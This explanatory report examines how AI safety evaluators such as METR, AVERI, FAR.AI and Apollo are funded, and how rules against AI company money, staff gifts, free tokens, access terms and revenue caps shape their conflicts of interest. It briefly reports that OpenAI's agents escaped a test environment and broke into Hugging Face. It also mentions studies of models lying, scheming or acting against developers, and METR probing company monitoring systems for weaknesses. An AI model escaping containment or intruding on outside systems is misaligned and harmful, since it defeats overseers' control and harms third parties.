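# Funding Transparency and Rules Against Industry Money at AI Safety Evaluators

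## Who pays AI evaluators, and which conflicts a funding policy addresses

AI safety evaluators are outside organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or review companies' claims about how safe their models are. Most are small nonprofits. They test the models of frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Much of the money and help offered to evaluators comes from these same firms, their employees or their shareholders. Since 2023, some evaluators have published policies on which of this support they will accept.

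### What evaluators do and who relies on them

In a typical evaluation, researchers put questions or staged situations to a model and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do in a field such as hacking or biology, others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying, and others check a company's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. If a result is worrying, the company can postpone the release or make the model refuse certain requests. Companies often report the results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model.

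AI companies run most of these evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations in 75 public system cards to the people who ran and funded them. Of the 519 evaluations it counts, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators recur across companies.

AI companies want outside evaluators for their specialist knowledge, and because a second team will think of ways to probe a model that the first team missed. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company gives outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards, so that they can measure the underlying ability. Governments need evidence on which to base rules. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued in a call for proposals that regulators and society need reliable measurements of what AI can do, and worried that current methods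 were not mature enough to supply them. Governments also lack automatic access to unreleased models. The US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, got early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI through a memorandum of understanding with each company, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Members of the public cannot test an unreleased model at all, so without an outside evaluator they have to rely on what the company tells them.

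AI safety tests are still rough, which leaves room for funding to influence them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. A biased tester using a settled method has to falsify something, but an AI evaluator makes many judgement calls: which abilities to test, how hard to push the model, whether an odd result belongs in the summary or in an appendix, and when to publish. A wish to keep a payer happy could bias several of these decisions without anyone writing anything false.

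### How money and help reach an evaluator

Serious testing is expensive. For a realistic hacking test, one testing team would need the kind of unpublished software flaw that costs $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), probably the best-known evaluator, has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, Business Standard reports. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits its recruiting, especially given what AI companies now pay.

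The simplest way to cover such costs is for the company to hire the evaluator and pay for the test. An evaluator that depends on these fees has a reason to choose tests the client will probably pass, and to soften its wording when the client fails, because the client decides whether to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might wonder before publishing an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator may also have other work with the client to lose. NPR reported that Accenture, a consulting firm that supplies evaluators to Anthropic, also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A harsh safety report might harm that work too.

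A company grant supports an evaluator's general work rather than a particular test. The two don't negotiate the scope of a contract, but the company can decline to renew the grant, so the evaluator may avoid the subjects that would most embarrass the company. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that developers sometimes fund the outside evaluators that help them test.

Gifts from company staff are harder to judge. An engineer who donates from her own salary does not represent her employer, and may well want tougher tests than her employer does. But many such donors hold shares in the company, and an evaluator that depends on their gifts might delay or soften a finding that would lower the value of those shares.

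In-kind support is help other than cash, such as free access to models, usage credits (tokens), equipment or office space. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. An evaluator that loses its tokens or early access may be unable to run the next test, so the most likely distortion is that it stays silent or softens its tone. In a report quoted by NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

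Philanthropic grants come from foundations and wealthy individuals, many of whom have no AI product to sell. These funders mostly influence which tests are run. A foundation that worries about catastrophe will pay for tests of catastrophic risk, and an evaluator that hopes for a second grant has little reason to test for anything else. With hundreds of such funders, their different priorities might balance out, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the money to a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, with a concentration well above what chance would produce.

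On paper, a gift from a donor with a holding (an ownership stake in an AI company, direct or through a fund) looks the same as a gift from a donor without one. A donor with a holding could lose money if an evaluator's finding delays a release or frightens buyers of the shares, and an evaluator that knows this may change when it publishes the finding or withhold it. The sums at stake are growing because the leading companies and their investors expect to profit from stock-market listings, as Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes.

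Under a government contract, a public agency pays the evaluator instead of an AI company. METR earns a small part of its income by giving technical assistance to the European AI Office, and lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. An agency can specify in the contract which test the evaluator runs. It may also prefer a particular result, for instance if its ministers are trying to attract AI companies or if it has a new rule to justify.

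Venture capital is the newest of these sources to draw attention. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year. Investors expect growth, which requires customers, and the customers with the most to spend on testing may be the companies being tested. A venture-funded evaluator therefore has a reason to build tests that customers like to buy. Its investors may also own shares in the companies it tests.

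All of these are motives. None of them is evidence that any particular evaluator has shaded a result.

### METR's origin and its money

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing these tests, she told TIME for *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She started the work as ARC Evals, inside the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave the center, and on 4 December it became a separate nonprofit called METR, according to METR's *Updates*.

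US tax-exempt organisations must file an annual financial return, the Form 990, and make it available to anyone. METR's public return covers 2024, its first full year on its own. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists contributions of $13,603,035 for that year, total revenue of $13,639,155 and expenses of $8,234,524. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its main lines of work could use something like $5 million in 2026. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, more than five times its contributions for all of 2024.

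The $13.6 million and the $71 million are not directly comparable. The first is from a return covering a single year, while the second is a commitment, which may be paid out over several years, and so is not an annual budget. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders that TED hosts, raised about $38 million for a joint programme of METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. METR's share is more than all the contributions on its 2024 return, so some of it must belong to other years.

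The return also lists zero for program services, the line where a charity would normally enter fees for its work. This is consistent, at least for 2024, with the statement in METR's *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. The return cannot confirm that METR also refuses company gifts, because gifts from companies and foundations would both be listed as contributions.

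More money has not removed METR's dependence on the industry's labour market. Barnes said in an interview cited by Business Standard that METR, which then had around 35 employees, was short of talent rather than money. AI companies often want, or already employ, the people METR wants to hire.

### Refusing, limiting and disclosing

An evaluator can refuse a kind of support, limit it, or disclose it. People often conflate these options in public debate, although they affect the evaluator's incentives quite differently.

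Refusing money from AI companies removes the incentive that comes with it. An evaluator with this rule publishes a statement that it takes no such money and states any exceptions. It has to find funding elsewhere, possibly from a donor who has a stake in an AI company.

Limits on industry money leave the incentive in place but are meant to keep it small. An evaluator might adopt a revenue cap, a ceiling on the share of its income that may come from AI companies, or exclude certain donors. Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual company employees other than senior decision-makers, provided they made up less than half of its funding. (METR's present rule is stricter and bars gifts from frontier company staff.) A percentage cap can still allow an evaluator to depend heavily on such money. Half of METR's contributions in 2024 would have been about $6.8 million, more than four fifths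 of its spending that year. That figure is the upper limit under such a cap, not an estimate of what staff gave, but an evaluator that lost that much would be in serious trouble.

Disclosing funding does not change the incentive it creates. The evaluator publishes a donor list or a note in the report and leaves readers to decide how far to discount the finding. They have to know the disclosure exists and be able to judge it, which is a lot to ask of someone who sees only one line from the evaluator in a system card.

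An organisation can use different remedies for different kinds of support. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies but accepts free tokens and discloses them. Much of the confusion about funding starts with such differences, since people may wrongly conclude that METR takes nothing from AI companies or that the free tokens are a fee. Anyone drafting a policy could list every kind of support, from fees to venture capital, and decide whether to refuse it, limit it to a stated amount or disclose it in a stated place. The list would also show any kind of support the policy doesn't yet cover.

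Even a well-drafted funding policy leaves some conflicts unaddressed. Companies also control evaluators' access to models and the time they have to test them. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release but got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of the people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. The natural remedy for such personal ties is recusal, which means keeping the person with the conflict away from the work, but that is not easy in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard,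 told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

### Why the question became public in autumn 2026

Few people outside the field had reason to ask who paid AI evaluators until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help reconstruct what happened. METR said it took no payment for the work, according to CNBC.

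In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on every frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. He named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to giving this access. Questions about METR followed within days. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported on METR staff who used to work at AI companies and on its donors' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted Amodei's commitment and concluded that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too small and too close to Anthropic, which could withdraw any authority METR had. A funding policy would not address METR's size or lack of independent authority, and Gyges cited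 social ties and shared offices as evidence of the closeness.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from Accenture, and Anthropic pays for them directly. It said it did this because the work was urgent, and conceded that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", CNBC reports. Anthropic said the money should come from government or pooled sources in the long term. A pooled fund combines money from several payers so that nobody can trace a payment to one of them. METR and other nonprofits were discussing trials of embedded evaluation with Anthropic, which the nonprofits would pay for themselves.

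On 29 September President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House, in which six large technology companies pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord left open who should pay the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, then published a letter on the conditions for embedded evaluation, asking companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In reply, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asked who funds the Forum's members and argued that most of them belong to one network, with some of the same people on their boards and effective altruist money funding their growth. A rule against AI company money would address only part of that complaint.

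## Writing and testing a rule against AI company money

The wording of such a rule determines how much of the complaint it addresses. An evaluator that announces "we take no industry money" still has to decide which companies count as industry, whether a personal gift from a company's engineer counts as company money, and whether to take a grant from a foundation that owns part of a company. METR is a good example because it publishes its wording and has changed its position on gifts from company staff.

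### METR's rule and how it tightened

METR states its rule in several places. On its About page, METR writes that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". Above its list of risk assessments, it adds that it "does not accept compensation for this work". In a note in *Why donate?*, METR says it turns down gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

The sentence on the About page describes what METR has done so far, and does not commit it to doing the same in future. The sentence on compensation describes a standing practice, but covers only risk assessments. METR uses that term for its tests of models, its reviews of companies' own risk reports, and its Frontier Risk Report, a study of the danger that AI agents used inside four companies will act against their developers' wishes. METR also advises companies on their safety policies, and lists that work under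 a separate heading. The note to donors is an outright ban, but it applies to people rather than companies. Together the sentences make a strict rule, but someone who finds only one of them will misjudge it. A drafter could prevent this by putting the record, the promise and the exceptions in one dated document.

METR banned all gifts from AI company staff at some point between 2025 and August 2026. Its earlier fundraising post, *FYI: METR is actively fundraising!*, described a looser rule, under which METR refused gifts only from senior decision-makers and kept other staff gifts below half of its funding. In that post, Barnes gave staff gifts as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". A reply to the post praised METR for winning the Audacious Project grant "last year". METR announced that grant on 9 October 2024, so the exchange dates from 2025. By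 August 2026, the full ban appeared on METR's page on every.org, the donation platform it recommends.

A ban is easier to run than a cap because METR only has to know where the donor works. Under the cap, METR could only have known at the end of a year whether staff gifts had stayed below half, because their share depended on what everyone else gave. If a large foundation had withdrawn in November, staff gifts that METR had accepted in good faith in March could have broken the rule.

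Enforcing a rule based on donors' employers takes some work. METR's every.org page shows some donors' names and comments but not their employers, and every.org passes the money on to METR in batches. An evaluator that posts a notice on its donation page relies on donors to apply the rule to themselves, unless it also asks each donor for their employer and returns gifts that break the rule.

### Which companies and which payments count

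METR writes "AI companies" when it describes its funding record and "frontier AI company" when it bans gifts from employees. A start-up that adapts other firms' models for use in hospitals is an AI company but not a frontier one, so METR's wording would allow gifts from the start-up's employees but not from the start-up itself.

The ban is also hard to apply to large companies with many businesses. METR says it has piloted frontier risk assessments with several companies, including Amazon. Under a strict reading of the ban, it would have to refuse a gift from an Amazon warehouse manager, who has no say over Amazon's models and may not know that it makes any. The ban might also miss Nvidia, which mainly sells chips but whose revenue depends on the companies that METR tests. A drafter can settle such cases with a list of named companies and a date for the next review. A description such as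 "developers of the most capable models" would stay accurate longer than a list, but the evaluator would have to decide each case after money has been offered, when it is least likely to decide well.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has a simpler rule and has refused all corporate money since mid-2022. Because the rule covers every corporation, whoever drafts it doesn't have to decide whether Nvidia is an AI company. But it also excludes money from firms with no stake in how a model performs, which a testing organisation with large computing bills may not want to give up. A policy institute can probably manage without that money more easily because its expenses are lower.

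The drafter then has to decide what counts as a payment. Fees and grants obviously do, but conference sponsorship, prizes, travel costs and speaking fees paid to an evaluator's own staff are easier to overlook. Those speaking fees never appear in the evaluator's accounts. Many large employers also match their employees' charitable gifts, so a donation from an engineer can bring a second from the company. METR's wording excludes both donations if the employer is a frontier company, because the first comes from an employee and the second is company funding.

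A young evaluator may also be part of a host organization that legally receives its donations. When METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, the page *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)* said that METR expected to receive the money donors gave through it, but that all gifts to the center through every.org were unrestricted. Anyone giving more than $10,000 could ask for a restriction. A rule that binds only the evaluator does little if the host takes AI company money and pays the evaluator's rent. The host needs to adopt the same rule or keep the evaluator's money in a separate account.

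### Whether staff may give

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, accepts donations from AI company staff, which METR now refuses. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier AI companies. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. Its donors included foundations, individuals, an insurer (the AI Underwriting Company), and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

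Brundage argued that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. The argument has some merit, since an engineer may understand her employer's weak points better than any foundation does. If evaluators turn such people away, they lose some of their best-informed supporters and must rely more on a few large funders with their own priorities.

The argument against staff gifts doesn't assume bad motives. An evaluator that receives a tenth of its budget from one company's engineers may hesitate over a finding that would lower the value of their shares, even if all of them would have welcomed the finding. Outsiders can't see the donors' motives, only that people who work at the company are paying for its evaluation.

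AVERI has less to lose from this than METR would. Brundage told Fortune that AVERI is a think tank and does not intend to conduct audits itself, so no company is awaiting an audit result from it. But it also works on audit standards, and a lenient standard would benefit every company that has to meet it. The AI Underwriting Company's gift raises a similar question, since an insurer that writes standards for AI has a commercial interest in audits that check compliance with them. AI Now's rule would exclude that gift, but METR's probably would not, because the insurer does not develop models.

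Both AVERI's description of its donors and METR's old rule separate senior people from the rest. That makes sense if the concern is influence, because an executive can decide whether an evaluator gets early access to a model, and a gift from her could look like part of a bargain. It makes less sense if the concern is financial interest, because an engineer who joined early may own far more of the company than an executive who arrived last year. A drafter should therefore ask for a donor's job if the main concern is influence, or what the donor owns if it is financial interest. METR now avoids the choice by refusing donations from everyone on the payroll. This means it turns away an employee with no shares but, as the test cases below show, can accept money from a former employee who holds millions of dollars in shares.

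### Seven test cases

Testing a draft rule on concrete cases is a quick way to find its gaps. The table applies METR's published wording to seven cases. METR might decide an individual case more strictly than its wording requires.

| Case | Does METR's wording allow it? |
|---|---|
| A company pays a fee for an evaluation | No |
| A company's charitable foundation offers a grant | Unclear: it depends on who directs the grant |
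| A serving employee of a frontier AI company gives | No, even through an intermediary |
| A former employee gives | Yes |
| A donor gives shares in a frontier AI company | Yes, unless the donor works at one |
| A foundation with a holding in a frontier AI company offers a grant | Yes |
| A company supplies free tokens | Yes, with disclosure |

The fee is easy to rule out. METR's statement that it takes no compensation for risk assessments does so, and almost any other refusal of AI company money would too.

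A grant from a company's foundation is harder because the foundation is a separate legal body, so its money could be read literally as not "funding from AI companies". The ban on gifts at the direction of employees might still apply. If the company's chief executive and two colleagues run the foundation, they are employees directing a grant. If an outside board runs it, no employee directs the grant and METR's wording allows it, even if all the foundation's wealth is in the company's shares. The evaluator's conflict is much the same either way, since the foundation will have less to give if a finding lowers the company's value. A drafter can cover both cases by naming foundations that a company controls and foundations that hold most of their wealth in its shares.

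METR's phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts that current employees make through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends gifts. Many wealthy donors give this way, and because the charity is the formal giver, a ban on gifts "by" employees would miss the money. The phrase does not cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose manager later chooses to support METR, because the manager made that decision, and METR does accept money from pooled funds. The word "employees" also does not obviously cover an outside director or an investor, although either may have more at stake than most of the staff.

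METR's ban doesn't mention former employees, so they can presumably donate. A waiting period of perhaps two years would address people who have only just left or might return, but not those who still own shares, which they can keep for decades. Asking donors whether they own shares would address the conflict more directly, but the question is intrusive, and someone giving $50 may reasonably decline to answer. An evaluator could ask only donors whose gifts are large enough that losing them would matter.

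METR invites gifts of stock through every.org on the same page as its ban on staff gifts. A retired teacher with Alphabet shares and an early investor with a large stake in Anthropic may both donate under the rule, because neither works at a frontier AI company. If an evaluator keeps $2 million in donated shares, a critical report that lowers their price by 10% costs it $200,000. Selling the shares on the day they arrive removes that conflict. METR presumably never holds the shares itself, because every.org passes donations on to it in unrestricted batches. But the donor may still own the rest of the stake, and the evaluator may hope for a second gift.

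The largest gap in METR's rule concerns foundations that own part of an AI company, because its wording covers who pays and who directs the payment but not what the payer owns. An evaluator could refuse money from all such foundations, but that would rule out nearly every endowment with money in an ordinary index fund, which will include Alphabet and Meta. A threshold is more workable. With a limit of 5% of a foundation's assets, a foundation worth $1 billion that owns $20 million of Alphabet through index funds would pass at 2%, and one with $300 million in Anthropic would fail at 30%. The rule also has to cover what the person behind the foundation owns. Some foundations have hardly any endowment and spend what a living founder gives them each year, so they can truthfully report no holdings while the founder owns a large stake in an AI company.

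Free tokens pass because METR treats them as an exception that it discloses.

A clause that settles the open cases might look like this, with numbers that each evaluator would have to choose for itself:

> We take no money from the companies on the attached list, from their subsidiaries, or from any foundation that they control or that holds most of its wealth in their shares. We take no gifts, directly or through a fund, from people who work for these companies or sit on their boards, or who did so in the past two years. We ask every donor of more than $10,000 whether they, or the person who finances them, hold more than 5% of their wealth in one of these companies, and we refuse the gift if they do. We sell donated shares on the day we receive them. We accept model access and usage credits from companies and publish an estimate of their value every year. Our board reviews the list every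 six months and publishes any exception within 30 days.

The clause is stricter than METR's wording and would cost more to follow. An evaluator that can't afford to refuse money from foundations with large holdings in an AI company could require disclosure instead and keep the rest of the clause. It would then have to tell readers about the holding whenever it reports on that company.

### What METR's conflict policy adds

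A money rule covers only donors, and METR has a conflict of interest policy for everything else. Its About page summarises the policy as a commitment to mitigate conflicts "where possible" and to disclose the remaining ones in its reports on companies. Putting mitigation first is sensible because disclosure is the weaker remedy. Disclosing conflicts in the reports is also sensible, because a reader deciding whether to trust a finding is much more likely to see them there than on a separate policy page. The policy's weakness is that "where possible" leaves METR to judge how much inconvenience it should accept to remove a conflict.

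METR's handling of one adviser shows the kind of tie that a money rule misses. METR's 2024 profile *Holden Karnofsky* lists Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, as an unpaid adviser and discloses that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial tie. Even a perfect ban on company money would leave this tie in place, because no money passed from a company to METR and an unpaid adviser is not a donor. In a good disclosure, METR would also state whether it kept him away from work on Anthropic.

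Outsiders can check only part of METR's funding against the rule and have to take its word for the rest. METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, and its policy covers funding and relationships with companies as well as unreleased models (*How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR, 2026). The policy is mainly meant to prevent leaks, and donors can have good reasons for privacy. Restricting what staff know about funding might even help them stay impartial, since they can't favour a donor they don't know about. An evaluator with confidential funding could ask an outside accountant to check all its gifts against the rule and publish only the result.

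Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) starts from the premise that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, so Apollo relies on its conflict-of-interest policy rather than refusing payment as METR does.

### Free tokens

METR doesn't say how much its "significant" free tokens are worth. It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, and the conflict of interest differs between these uses.

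Tokens that a company supplies so that METR can test the company's own model are hard to call a gift. The company wants the test, or should want it, and it would be strange for METR to pay to look for faults. Kahn reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks. Under that approach, free access is a cost of selling a risky product, and the evaluator owes the company nothing for it.

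Tokens for research and engineering are closer to cash. If METR's programmers use a company's model to write software, the company is covering an expense that METR would otherwise pay from donations. Barnes wrote that several companies gave METR continuing free access for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them. An evaluator that relies on free tokens for its daily work would have to find the money elsewhere if the companies stopped providing them. It could limit the problem by accepting free tokens only for testing the giver's own models and paying the public price for everything else.

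Publishing the value of free tokens would help readers in any case, because the word "significant" could describe either a convenience or a serious dependence. The value is easy to calculate. An evaluator that used 10 billion free tokens in a year, at a public price of $10 per million, received help worth $100,000. For an organisation that spends over $8 million a year, as METR did in 2024, that would be a convenience, but help worth $3 million would be a serious dependence.

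Tokens can also give the company information. If an evaluator runs its tests on the company's servers, the company may be able to see the questions and prepare its next model for them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot meant to prevent this, in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Under such a design, the evaluator still depends on Google for access but no longer reveals its test by accepting it.

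### Dependence on access

Critics of rules against industry money argue that they can replace dependence on AI companies' money with dependence on access to their models. A company that doesn't fund an evaluator can still withhold its next model. For an organisation that tests new models, that may be a worse threat than a budget cut, because donors can replace lost money but only the company can supply its unreleased model.

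Most of METR's published risk assessments involved this kind of cooperation. METR labels each one either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and 19 of the 22 on its list are labelled "Partnership". The other three all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download. METR didn't necessarily need the company's help for each of the 19, since it could have paid to test the public version of many of these models. But it would have had to wait for the release, and it couldn't have seen the internal information that some of its assessments rely on.

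The quality of access also varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, which makes their results less rigorous. They note that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A company can therefore reward an evaluator it likes with an extra week and give another the bare minimum, and neither evaluator could easily prove what happened.

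METR accepts part of the criticism, as its own disclosure about staying on cordial terms with the companies shows.

METR gained much deeper access to Anthropic in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with AI alignment colleagues.

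A laptop and a desk are trivial gifts next to METR's budget, but the access is very valuable. Six people are about a sixth of the 35 or so METR employed when Business Standard reported on it. If METR builds a large part of its work around what these six can see, Anthropic could undo that work by ending the arrangement. Sharing an office may matter as well, because people who eat together and ask each other for help find it harder to write that the others have been careless.

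METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices because Anthropic has given up the right to approve them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, including customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege and certain details of model architecture. If METR removes anything, it may tell the public what kind of material it was and whether it thinks the removal was justified, so it could object publicly if Anthropic tried to hide a finding this way.

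These rights are valuable, and stronger than those of Anthropic's other outside evaluators. UA.News describes three tiers of outside assessment at the company, with METR so far alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A funding policy alone doesn't show readers how free an evaluator is to publish. An evaluator could refuse all industry money and still be in the lowest tier, with less freedom to report bad news than a paid contractor whose contract lets it publish.

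Legal privilege is the redaction category that most needs watching. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, partly to keep the findings confidential. If Anthropic did this routinely, privilege could cover much of what METR would most want to report, even though the category sounds narrow. METR's right to comment on removals is a fair safeguard, as long as METR uses it.

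Publication rights protect a finished report, but they do less to protect the decision about what to write, because METR still has a reason to want its access renewed. The best evidence on that decision is what METR publishes about companies that give it access. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI systems automating AI research. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR (2026) wrote. It criticised the small sample and question framing in Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, in October and November.

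So at least one company has not punished METR for a harsh public verdict, which is evidence, though not decisive, against the most pessimistic version of the objection. Criticising a company's reasoning harms the company less than reporting that its model is too dangerous to release, and METR has not yet had to test the arrangement with a finding of that kind. METR employees have also spent three weeks at a time looking for weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and later OpenAI, and found new ones at both. Companies benefit from such findings because they can fix the faults, so METR's freedom to publish them is little evidence of how a company would respond to an unwelcome finding.

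Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get rotating teams of examiners, while METR has six people who will struggle to keep up with the internal documents. Rotation matters for independence as well as workload, since an examiner who moves on after a year or two has less time to grow close to the bank's staff. Krell doesn't mention a bigger difference, which is that banks are legally required to accept their examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and can presumably withdraw the invitation.

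An evaluator can weaken a company's threat to withdraw access by negotiating for a fixed access period, enough notice to finish any report in progress, and a promise that the company will publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early. It can also maintain enough work at other companies that losing one would be damaging but survivable. It can publish the access terms next to its funding policy so that readers can see what each company can take away.

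## Taking AI company money under stated limits

Some evaluators charge the companies they test and rely on written limits to keep the fees from affecting their findings. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit incorporated in 2022, caps the share of its revenue from AI developers. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people who control them, has no cap but refuses certain kinds of payment. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), relies mainly on editorial independence and disclosure.

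### The case for charging

An evaluator that tests a commercial model for free gives the company something it would otherwise have to buy. A foundation that pays for a $300,000 test is in effect making a grant to a company that may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where it can, to avoid subsidising them, and offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. Epoch charges at least as much as industry consultants for the same reason, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. A donor might still think the test worth funding, because the company didn't pay for the finding.

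Companies in other industries routinely pay for their own inspections. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of an inspection system that now covers cars and medical devices. Apollo Research also wants AI evaluation to be modelled on "larger, well-established industries", and asks for payment until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms to look promising. But an AI evaluator may have only five or six large potential clients, so losing one after a failed evaluation would matter much more than it does to an inspection body with thousands.

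Philanthropy may also provide too little money for evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that would be $200 million a year from each, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. Fees would also let an evaluator start without first persuading one of the few foundations that fund this work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. The field will probably have only a handful of evaluators if only a few foundations pay for evaluation.

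### What a harsh report could cost

An evaluator that writes a harsh report risks losing the client. For example, if it charges $400,000 per test and the company releases three models a year, a harsh report on the first model puts $800,000 of work at risk that year and $1.2 million in every later year. The evaluator would know this even if the contract didn't mention it. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom, who wants government to license evaluators, told CNBC that without such oversight evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

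Koivula and Tlaie compare the problem to the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron could have cut those fees without the embarrassment of dismissing its auditor. An AI company could put similar pressure on an evaluator that also sells it advice or software. This single case shows that a famous firm may risk its reputation to keep a large client happy, but not how often this happens.

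Reputation is still paid evaluators' best defense. A company hires an outside tester partly because outsiders will believe the result, and an evaluator known for soft reports can offer little of that credibility. This works if readers can tell a demanding test from an easy one. Accountants can check each other's work against shared standards. AI evaluators don't have a uniform set of rules, as NPR reports, and an easy test can look respectable in a system card.

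### FAR.AI's 10% cap

FAR.AI limits the money it takes from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total annual revenue. The limit also covers money from charities that act on a developer's behalf, which METR's wording does not cover.

The 10% limit applies to total income, including the company money, so FAR.AI can take up to one ninth of its other income from developers. If it raises $18 million elsewhere, it can take $2 million from developers, which is 10% of the resulting $20 million. If its other income halves to $9 million, the allowance halves to $1 million.

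The second case would be painful if FAR.AI lost the money late in the year. It might already have earned $2 million from developers, which would now be 18% of its $11 million total. To get back under the cap, it would have to return or postpone $1 million just after losing $9 million. An evaluator in that position would be strongly tempted to make an exception, so a drafter should decide in advance what happens. One option is to let the evaluator finish contracts it has already signed but bar new ones until the share is back under 10%.

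Large grants can also distort an annual cap on company money, because US nonprofits generally record an unconditional multi-year grant in full when the funder commits to it. An evaluator whose only other income is a three-year grant of $27 million could take $3 million from companies in the first year and nothing in the next two, even if it spent the grant evenly. If it applied the cap to its total income over the three years instead, it could take $1 million a year.

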